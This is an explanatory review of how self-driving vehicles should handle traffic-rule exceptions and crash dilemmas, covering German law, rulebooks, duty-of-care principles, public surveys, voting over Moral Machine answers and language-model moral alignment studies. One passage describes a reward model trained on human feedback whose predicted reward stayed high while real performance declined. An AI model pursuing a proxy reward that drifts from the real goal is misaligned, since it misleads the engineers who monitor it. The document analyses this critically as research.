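The main provisions are in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz. The November 2023 version requires a vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the vehicle cannot avoid endangering one life or another, the system must not weight lives by personal features.

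That section does not repeat the code's bans on offsetting victims and sacrificing uninvolved people. CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* notes that the law does not explicitly prohibit quantitative assessments, so a manufacturer might argue that its vehicles are allowed to count the people at risk. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, find it more plausible that the law follows the commission and the court, which both rejected offsetting lives. They want the public sector to state this clearly rather than leave the question to companies.

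The law also does not define personal features. Kriebitz and colleagues ask whether a vehicle might be allowed to hit a jaywalker rather than someone obeying the law, and doubt that obedience to the law is comparable to age or ethnicity. Crossing on red is an action, so it is unlikely to count as a "personal feature". German law may therefore allow a rule that gives less weight to people who cross on red, even though it prohibits one that gives less weight to the elderly.

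Section 1e also covers ordinary rule-breaking. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the only way past is across a solid line. The vehicle must stop in the safest possible place, switch on its hazard lights, suggest a manoeuvre to the supervisor and send the data needed to judge it. The supervisor then decides whether to approve the manoeuvre and so allow an exception to the traffic rule. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger someone, even if the supervisor orders it.

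Human supervision keeps a person responsible for each exception, but it fails if the supervisors are overloaded, as Waymo's remote staff were during the San Francisco power cut.

### Rulebooks

Engineers at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, wanted vehicles to handle such conflicts themselves. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) turn each rule into a score for how badly an outcome violates it, so that a vehicle that must break a rule can still minimize the violation. A score of 0 means full compliance. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the score could be the time the car spends above 45, perhaps multiplied by how far it exceeds the limit. For harm to people, it could be the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies.

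A rulebook ranks these rules by priority. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A violates more than B does, A violates some higher-ranking rule less. If every rule has its own rank, this is lexical priority. A rulebook may also leave some rules unranked relative to each other, and it then leaves some outcomes unranked too.

For example, suppose an automated vehicle is behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, and the opposite lane is empty. The vehicle can stay behind, squeeze past within its lane or cross the line. It should leave 1.5 metres of clearance, but squeezing past would leave only 0.7. All figures in this example are invented.

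| Option | Missing clearance | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 m | 0 s | 60 s |
| Squeeze past | 0.8 m | 0 s | 0 s |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 6 s | 0 s |

If clearance ranks first, the line second and delay third, the vehicle stays behind the cyclist. If delay ranks second and the line third, it crosses the line. If the line ranks first and clearance last, it squeezes past the cyclist, which obeys the law on the line but is more dangerous than waiting or crossing. If a rulebook puts clearance first and doesn't rank the other two, the vehicle can't squeeze past, but the manufacturer can choose whether it waits or crosses.

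Such gaps are deliberate. Censi and colleagues prove that manufacturers can put unordered rules in order, merge rules of equal rank, or add new rules at the bottom without reversing any ranking in the original rulebook. A regulator could set the most important priorities and let companies fill in the rest. Censi and colleagues think priorities concerning safety and liability should come from national or global regulation after an informed public debate, not from engineers.

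Strict priority causes trouble in everyday driving because a vehicle that ranks delay above the line will cross it to avoid a delay of one second. A designer can prevent this by counting only delay beyond the first 30 seconds, or by merging the two rules into one score, such as the seconds of delay plus five times the seconds spent over the line. Staying behind then scores 60 and crossing scores 30, so the vehicle crosses, but it would wait if the delay were only 20 seconds. Someone has to choose the weight of five, and public surveys could help with that, but no choice of weight can affect the higher-ranking rule about clearance.

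The highest-ranked rule causes the same difficulty. Crossing the line always adds a tiny risk of a head-on collision. If the first rule is to minimise expected harm, and staying behind is even slightly safer, the vehicle will never overtake. It needs a threshold below which it ignores differences in risk, similar to the cap on risk in the planner by Geisslinger and colleagues.

A test by Censi and colleagues shows how much the ranking can matter in a crash. They fed the planner false input in which two oncoming vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and the impact would be slower. When avoiding collisions that would be its fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane, even though it would hit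 the vehicle on the wrong side at a higher speed. A manufacturer that wants to avoid liability has a financial reason to prefer the second ranking, so it should not make the choice.

In 2019, nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They grouped the rules into about a dozen priority levels. Members of the public could reasonably discuss how to order a dozen levels, but could hardly do so for 200 rules.

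### Duties to each road user

A rulebook can contain any priorities. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose specific ones, based on the duty of care in American law. This is the duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. Their principles amount to four instructions:

1. Maintain the duty of care to every road user, and never breach the duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
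2. Break a traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, when obeying the rule cannot prevent the collision and would cause greater harm, and when breaking it does not breach the duty to anyone else.
3. Otherwise, obey every explicit traffic rule.
4. Where a rule requires judgment, choose manoeuvres that help traffic to move, unless they create an unreasonable risk.

The second instruction resembles the legal defence of necessity, in which defendants admit an offence but argue that they had no other reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. In a case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, a California judge wrote that nobody has to bleed to death to obey the Vehicle Code.

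The planner applies the principles by surrounding the vehicle with two zones. The duty-of-care zone is the minimum distance that reasonable care requires, which depends on speed, the road surface and the type of road user. The collision zone is a distance close to zero, plus an allowance for sensor errors. If somebody enters the duty-of-care zone, the vehicle tries to restore the distance while obeying traffic law. It may break a traffic rule only if it predicts that somebody will enter the collision zone, and breaking the rule must not bring anyone else into the duty-of-care zone.

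D'Amato and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who suddenly steps into the road. If the opposite lane is empty, the vehicle crosses a double yellow line to avoid the collision. If a car is coming, it brakes as hard as it can within its lane, even if it will still hit the pedestrian.

The principles treat any collision as harm, regardless of severity, so the vehicle would hit the pedestrian at a deadly speed even if swerving would only bruise the people in the oncoming car. D'Amato and colleagues concede that their principles do not guarantee the best outcome, but argue that the vehicle at least does not draw new people into a crash, and that no software engineer calculates what one person is worth compared with another. These are serious reasons not to swerve into other people, but the zones also protect objects, and the same reasons are weak when the vehicle would only scrape a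 parked car. The German code handles this case better because it puts people before property. Designers could adopt that priority by letting the vehicle hit objects when nobody is inside or behind them.

With the zones as written, the vehicle in the running example stays in its lane, because the other manoeuvres would bring it into contact with the bystander or the barrier. It would do the same if thirty people were crossing.

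The exception for emergencies does not apply to the slow cyclist, because no collision is imminent. If the law simply forbids crossing the line, the vehicle must stay behind. If the law allows crossing to get around an "obstruction", the fourth instruction applies, and the vehicle may pass when this is reasonably safe. D'Amato and colleagues accept a double-parked car as an obstruction, but whether a moving cyclist counts as one is open to interpretation. A rulebook can produce either decision on the same road, depending on its priorities, whereas under these principles the decision depends on the wording of the law. The German procedure would not help either, since the vehicle can legally continue behind the cyclist and has no need to ask for permission.

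### Experts and the public on breaking rules

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts, 12 from academia and six from industry, about almost exactly this situation. The experts watched a video of an automated vehicle approaching a cyclist who was travelling at half its speed on a road with double yellow lines. The opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had to reach an important meeting.

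Only one expert, a specialist in the legal aspects of automated vehicles, explicitly said that the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. Several argued that it should overtake because a queue might form, drivers might become frustrated, and a car following closely can be stressful for the cyclist. Experts who mentioned safety disagreed about whether the risk came from overtaking or from holding up traffic.

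The researchers mainly asked the experts what would happen next, and many answered with a prediction, often that a human driver would take over and overtake. The 17-to-one split was therefore not a vote. The description also mentioned the passenger's deadline but no particular needs of the cyclist, which may have made overtaking seem more attractive.

Suryana and colleagues conclude that vehicles should always put safety first, obey the law by default, and depart from it for comfort or efficiency only if safety is "fully maintained". Taken literally, that condition would rule out nearly all overtaking. One of their experts observed that a vehicle that aimed for zero risk might never move. In the video, no safe passing zone was in sight, and the lines were there for safety reasons, so they were evidence that passing was risky.

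The public may be less willing than these experts to accept such exceptions. For *Self-driving but guided by people*, Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 2,000 people in Britain about an urban self-driving bus service and held two workshops. Workshop participants strongly favoured a bus that always obeyed the rules of the road. But when survey respondents had to choose between the bus breaking a rule and causing a collision with injuries, they wanted it to minimise harm.

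Reed and colleagues see a divergence in the answers that needs more research, and suggest that some participants may have understood the scenarios differently. The answers are compatible if people want vehicles to obey the law except when someone would otherwise get hurt, which is close to what D'Amato and colleagues propose. The workshops and survey also found broad support for protecting all road users equally, which supports the German ban on using personal features, and for never taking risks to save time or money. This last principle counts against crossing a solid line to get a passenger to a meeting, but it does not settle cases where waiting behind the cyclist is itself dangerous.

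### Good drivers as a legal standard

Regulators also describe acceptable driving by comparing vehicles with a good human driver. Guidelines from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe use models of a "competent and careful" driver. According to Suryana and colleagues, these models show how such a driver would respond when, for example, another car cuts in or the car ahead brakes. Regulators can then compare an automated vehicle's following distance, and the time it leaves before a possible collision, with those of the modelled driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also refers to the safety of careful and competent human drivers.

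This standard is easier for the public to understand than a set of weights. It also works well where everyone benefits from the same manoeuvre, as in most of the UN's scenarios. It gives less guidance on the cyclist, because a careful driver and a competent one might disagree about whether to wait. In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) point out that people have debated for more than a century what good driving is. They propose the concept of "Drivership" to bring together the many existing principles and models.

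Human drivers also break rules routinely. In 2018, Britain's Law Commission asked for comments on whether automated vehicles should sometimes mount the kerb, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians. According to MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), the Commission's paper favoured a speed tolerance similar to the one British police generally apply, 10% of the limit plus 2 miles per hour. A vehicle could then drive at 35 in a 30 zone. D'Amato and colleagues would not allow this outside an emergency, because other drivers' speeding is no legal defence.

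These rules and proposals involved the public to very different degrees. The German commission held five plenary meetings and heard outside experts at a separate meeting, but its account of its work mentions no public consultation. The Law Commission invited comments before settling its recommendations. Reed and colleagues asked a large sample of people and offer the results as a starting point for an ethical goal function. Censi and colleagues leave the most important priorities to a public debate that had not yet happened.

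D'Amato and colleagues see no need for such a debate. They regard existing law as a social contract in which legislators and courts have already balanced safety against mobility. This gives their principles some democratic legitimacy. Another advantage of strict compliance is that any change in the law would immediately change how the vehicles drive.

But legislators wrote traffic laws for human drivers, who often bend them and are seldom stopped by the police. A speed limit of 30 that most drivers treat as 35 becomes a different policy if every vehicle obeys it exactly. Courts also rule on very few of these questions, and an appeal court's decision in one American state does not bind courts in the others. D'Amato and colleagues want a developer who thinks a rule hinders traffic without making it safer to raise this with regulators, and to keep the vehicle obeying the rule in the meantime.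 This seems right for the rule against crossing a solid line. Waiting behind a cyclist does little harm, and a regulator has to defend a rule change in public, while a company could program its own exception without telling anyone.

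## Learning moral choices from people's answers

The approaches described so far all start from a written rule, which designers revise where the public objects. Some computer scientists start without a rule. They collect people's choices, fit a model to them, and have the vehicle pick whatever the model predicts people would choose. Gros and colleagues partly did this by fitting goal functions to survey answers, but they still chose six attributes themselves and used one set of weights for everyone.

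### A vote among models of voters

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a decision system from Moral Machine answers. It works in four steps:

1. **Collect comparisons.** The researchers used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.
2. **Learn each voter's preferences.** The system describes each outcome by 23 features. They include the number of characters of each of the 20 types, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. Each voter's model scores an outcome with a weighted sum of these features.
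3. **Average the weights.** A vehicle has no time to consult 1.3 million models in an emergency, so the system combines them into one beforehand.
4. **Choose.** The vehicle scores each available manoeuvre with the averaged weights and picks the highest.

People do not always answer consistently, so the second step treats each choice as partly random. The probability that a voter prefers outcome X to outcome Z is Φ(score of X − score of Z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for X gives 84%. The software then fits the weights to each voter's answers, much as Gros and colleagues fitted theirs to a whole sample.

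Different voting rules often produce different winners. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that if the averaged model describes the electorate, the outcome with the highest score wins or ties under many common rules, including a simple count of first choices. An average can describe an electorate badly, and the proof does not cover that case.

To test the averaging step, the researchers compared the averaged model's choice with the result of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. These figures do not measure how well the system predicts real people's choices, because the voters in the comparison were models too. Those models are also rough, since 14 answers cannot determine 23 weights. In a simulation where the researchers knew the true preferences, the system picked the right winner 84.3% of the time with 30 answers per voter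 and 92.4% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in individual answers to cancel out across voters, which should happen with random slips but not with a misunderstanding that many voters share.

The features contain no probabilities. In the running example, the system would compare three options: two deaths in the lane, one on the pavement, or one at the barrier. It would not account for the bystander on the pavement being more likely to die than the passenger at the barrier. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and they intend the system only as a last resort, when neither technical ways of avoiding the dilemma nor legal constraints have settled the matter.

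### How averaging hides a minority

In an invented example, three voters choose between manoeuvres that differ in whether they protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians and whether they obey traffic law. Ana and Ben want to protect passengers and are indifferent to the law. Chloe wants to protect pedestrians but cares even more about obeying the law.

| Voter | Protecting passengers over pedestrians | Obeying the law |
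|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.29 |

The average describes someone who moderately favours passengers and cares a little about the law, which fits none of the three voters. It loses Chloe's wish to protect pedestrians, so the vehicle protects the passengers whenever two manoeuvres are equally legal. Chloe gets her way against the other two only when a manoeuvre that is one point better for passengers is more than about 1.7 points worse on legality.

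Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out how often a minority wins under this method. Each voter's weights can be drawn as an arrow, with the first weight as the horizontal distance and the second as the vertical. Chloe's arrow points 120° away from Ana's and Ben's, and the average arrow is 30° from theirs. If the differences between manoeuvres are equally likely to point in any direction, then

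minority's share of disputes won = angle between average and majority / angle between minority and majority

Chloe therefore wins 30/120, or 25%, of her disputes with Ana and Ben, although she makes up a third of the voters. The share falls as the disagreement grows. A one-third minority would win 32% of disputes at an angle of 60°, 16% at 150° and none at 180°. Real crashes are unlikely to spread so evenly over all directions, so the exact percentages matter less than this pattern.

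Chloe would do even worse in a separate vote on each dilemma, because Ana and Ben would outvote her every time. Averaging can protect a minority better than voting, but it seems to have rarely done so in the Moral Machine data. With two options, the averaged model's choice differed from that of most voter models in only about 1.8% of cases.

Feffer and colleagues give every voter's set of weights the same overall size. In the original method, voters who follow their own preferences more consistently get larger weights, and so more influence on the average. If Chloe's weights were three times as large, she would win about 66% of the disputes. Someone who answers carefully may deserve more influence than someone who clicks at random, but the original method would also give more influence to a fanatic who never wavers.

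Voters can also gain by lying. If Ana and Ben know Chloe's weights, they can report 0.90 for protecting passengers and −0.43 for obeying the law, as if they wanted vehicles to break it. This cancels Chloe's weight on the law, so the average reflects only their preference for passengers. Chloe can exaggerate in return. But Feffer and colleagues prove that if the two sides reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. There may be no equilibrium if the groups are similar in size and want nearly opposite things. For a minority of one third, this happens when the angle between the two groups' weights is 150° or more.

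Moral Machine users could not report weights directly, and they had little reason to lie about a hypothetical crash. They would have more reason to lie if a regulator announced that their answers would govern real vehicles, and an organised campaign could probably find out what its opponents wanted.

One alternative is to use the weights of a randomly chosen voter. Chloe would then win a third of the disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying. But it would be hard to tell a victim's family that the vehicle had followed a randomly chosen stranger's opinions. Using the median of each weight also removes the reward for lying in this two-group model, but Ana and Ben would win every time. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters by several models instead of one. This would keep Chloe's view visible, but the vehicle would still need a rule for combining the models.

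### A reward model trained on two people's preferences

Developers of language models often train them with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to predict which behaviour they would approve of. The language model then learns to act in ways that earn a high predicted reward. In August 2026, *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues) applied this method to crash dilemmas.

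One study used 200 written scenarios, 160 for training and 40 for testing, in which braking could not prevent a collision and the vehicle could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. Separately, human raters saw pairs of vehicle behaviours and picked the more ethical one. The reward model scores each behaviour and uses the difference to calculate the probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring one. It uses the same formula that Sütfeld and colleagues used for their obstacles, in which a one-point difference gives a probability of 73%. The learned reward made up 70% of what the vehicle's decision model was designed to maximise, and basic safety rules made up the other 30%.

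The researchers compared the model's decisions with utilitarian labels, which they derived from written rules by picking the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties. The model matched 17 of the 40 labels in the test scenarios (42.5%). Always swerving left would have matched half of the labels in the full set of 200. When the researchers removed the human feedback and trained the model directly on a reward they had designed, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The model could therefore learn the utilitarian rule, so the problem came from the feedback or from how the reward model learned from it.

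According to Mbrice and colleagues, the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over minimising casualties, and the model learned that preference. They conclude that such training teaches ethics "as humans live it". But with only two raters, both recruited from a general college population, the study does not measure public opinion, though it does illustrate how training on human feedback can go wrong.

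Even for these two people, the explanation is doubtful. The utilitarian labels count only pedestrians, so a vehicle that sacrificed its passenger to spare pedestrians would usually match them. The trained model also swerved right but never left, and a preference for heroism should not depend on the direction of the swerve. The researchers attribute part of the problem to overfitting, meaning the reward model learned accidental features of a small set of answers. During training, the predicted reward levelled off at a high value while the actual result, measured by the utilitarian standard, kept getting worse, so an engineer who watched only the predicted reward would not have noticed the decline.

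The researchers also trained a "Kantian" version, for which the correct answer was always to stay on course. It learned to do so, but Mbrice and colleagues rightly treat this only as a check that the software worked, because a vehicle that ignored every pedestrian would have had a perfect score.

### How close language models come to the human average

Language models learn from text that includes many moral opinions. Researchers have given these models written versions of Moral Machine dilemmas to see whether their choices resemble people's.

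Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models in 107 languages. They measured how often each model spared one group over another on six attributes, such as humans over pets and the young over the old, and compared the results with people's answers. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, came reasonably close to the human answers. The models matched people about equally well in widely spoken languages and in those with few speakers. Wording affected the models' answers somewhat. When the researchers paraphrased each dilemma five times for two of the models, at least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9% of cases.

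GPT-4o Mini was furthest from the human answers, mainly because it tended to choose the same side of an attribute nearly every time. For example, it always spared humans over pets. The measure can penalize a model for always giving the more popular answer. If people spare the young in 75% of dilemmas, a model that always spares them counts as less human than one that spares them 75% of the time. The measure also cannot show whether the second model spares the old for a good reason, such as there being more of them, or at random.

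*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, used a similar measure with all nine Moral Machine attributes. It covers 75 versions of language models, from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Standard models answered 10,000 dilemmas each, and models that reason at length before answering got 5,000. From the answers, the study calculates each model's average marginal component effects and their distance from the human ones:

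D = √(sum of (model's effect − human effect)² over the nine attributes)

For instance, if a model's effects were 0.30 higher than people's for age, 0.40 higher for inaction, and the same for the rest, its distance would be √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.

Larger models were closer to the human average, but the distance shrank slowly, in proportion to size to the power of −0.10. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer, and at that rate, halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times as large. Size explained about half of the variation between models, and large models differed less from one another. Release date made no clear difference after accounting for size, though 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a trend to appear.

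Models that reasoned at length were also closer, and the difference was greater for small models. The study's coefficients imply that reasoning reduced the distance by about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters, 20% at 10 billion and 9% at 100 billion. The estimated benefit had disappeared by a trillion parameters.

These results do not necessarily mean that larger models have better moral judgment. The Moral Machine's findings were published in 2018 and have been widely discussed, so a larger model may have been trained on more text about what participants preferred. The study argues that memorisation is unlikely because it generated new combinations of characters, but a model could match people's answers to a new dilemma if its training text reported that most people spare the young. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested, so extending the trend to current models would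 be a guess, particularly for those whose developers do not publish their size.

### Training on an explicit moral preference

Instead of learning from people's answers, a model can learn from examples that follow from a theory. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, which first appeared in 2025, did this with GPT-4o. It created two versions, each trained on 400 examples of the prisoner's dilemma, a social dilemma between two players who can cooperate or betray each other. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff. The "moral" version learned to maximise

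0.5 × its expected payoff + 0.5 × its payoff if the other player acted as it does

The second term is a simple form of Kant's idea that people should act only on principles that everyone could adopt. Suppose that in a simplified game, two players each get 75 if both cooperate and 30 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 90 and the victim 20. If the other player is equally likely to do either, cooperating has an expected payoff of 47.5 and betraying 60, so the rational player betrays. The moral player compares 0.5 × 47.5 + 0.5 × 75 = 61.25 for cooperating with 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30 = 45 for betraying, and cooperates.

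The researchers then asked both versions, and the original GPT-4o, questions from the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues about vehicles that might sacrifice their passengers. All three judged it moral to sacrifice one passenger for ten pedestrians in every session. Since the original model also gave this answer, it can't be attributed to the training. The models' answers differed when the researchers asked how likely they were, on a scale from 0 to 100, to buy a vehicle that saves the most lives.

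| Passenger travelling with the respondent | Original GPT-4o | Rational version | Moral version | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family member | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
| Co-worker | 71 | 88 | 67 | 37 |

The moral version's answers hardly depended on who was in the car, which fits a principle that treats everyone alike, but the original model's answers did not vary much either. Training on the game changed the rational version's answers about vehicles, but not in the way self-interest would predict. A purely selfish buyer should prefer a vehicle that protects its passengers, and should answer the same way whether riding with a relative or a co-worker, because the danger to the buyer is the same. Yet the rational version was much less willing to buy the life-saving vehicle when a family member was on board, and it had almost no interest in a protective vehicle in either case.

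This method makes the intended theory explicit, so critics can dispute the theory before anyone trains a model on it. The model may still fail to apply the theory outside its training examples. Designers who want a vehicle to follow Kantian ethics would need to train and test it on driving decisions, including ordinary ones.

### Is the average human answer a sound target?

A model at a distance of zero from the human average would share every average preference, including those a vehicle should not have. German law requires a vehicle to ignore age and gender when it cannot avoid endangering someone. The human effects are 0.49 for age and 0.12 for gender, so a model that ignored both but matched people on the other seven attributes would be at a distance of √(0.49² + 0.12²) = 0.50. The simplest fit in the scaling study puts a typical model with a trillion parameters at about 0.7. Much of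 the distance that developers might try to remove could therefore come from ignoring age and gender as the law requires.

Preferences also differ between countries. If the effect of age were 0.8 in one country and 0.2 in another of equal size, a model with an effect of 0.5 would match the average but neither country. The human average in the scaling study comes mostly from people in Western countries, so a model could move closer to it while moving away from what people elsewhere prefer.

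Matching each country separately would avoid this, but the models in one test did it poorly. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* adapted three Moral Machine preferences to robots that must decide whom to help first. Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, made 57,600 decisions in settings from the United States, China, Japan and Mexico, each in the local language. The researchers checked whether a model favoured, for example, the larger group more strongly in countries where Moral Machine users did. They compared countries in pairs and scored each model from −1 (every pair in the wrong order) to 1 (every pair in the right order). The overall score was 0.09. When the choice was between many people and few, nearly half of the results showed no difference between countries.

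Telling the models which country they were in and asking them to reason step by step sometimes made the results worse. Only descriptions of local tendencies, with examples on both sides, helped consistently. So although models built to reason came closer to the global average, prompting a model to reason does not reliably make it sensitive to local differences. The audit covered decisions about help rather than crashes, and its models were not the newest, but it shows why measuring only a model's distance from a global average is too crude a test.

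Even if a model matched each country's average preferences perfectly, people within each country would still disagree. A national average can hide Chloe's preference as easily as a global one can. Changing a vehicle's priorities at every border would also need a better justification than that people in the two countries gave different answers.

Human answers are more useful for finding errors. If a model spares pets over people, a regulator can see that its choices are far from the human average and investigate. Learned weights can also fill gaps in a theory. Designers could give every person's life the same weight, as the German rules require, and use people's answers only to decide how much it should matter that someone crossed on red. They would need to ask a representative sample questions that include probabilities, and they should report how many people disagreed as well as the average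 answer.
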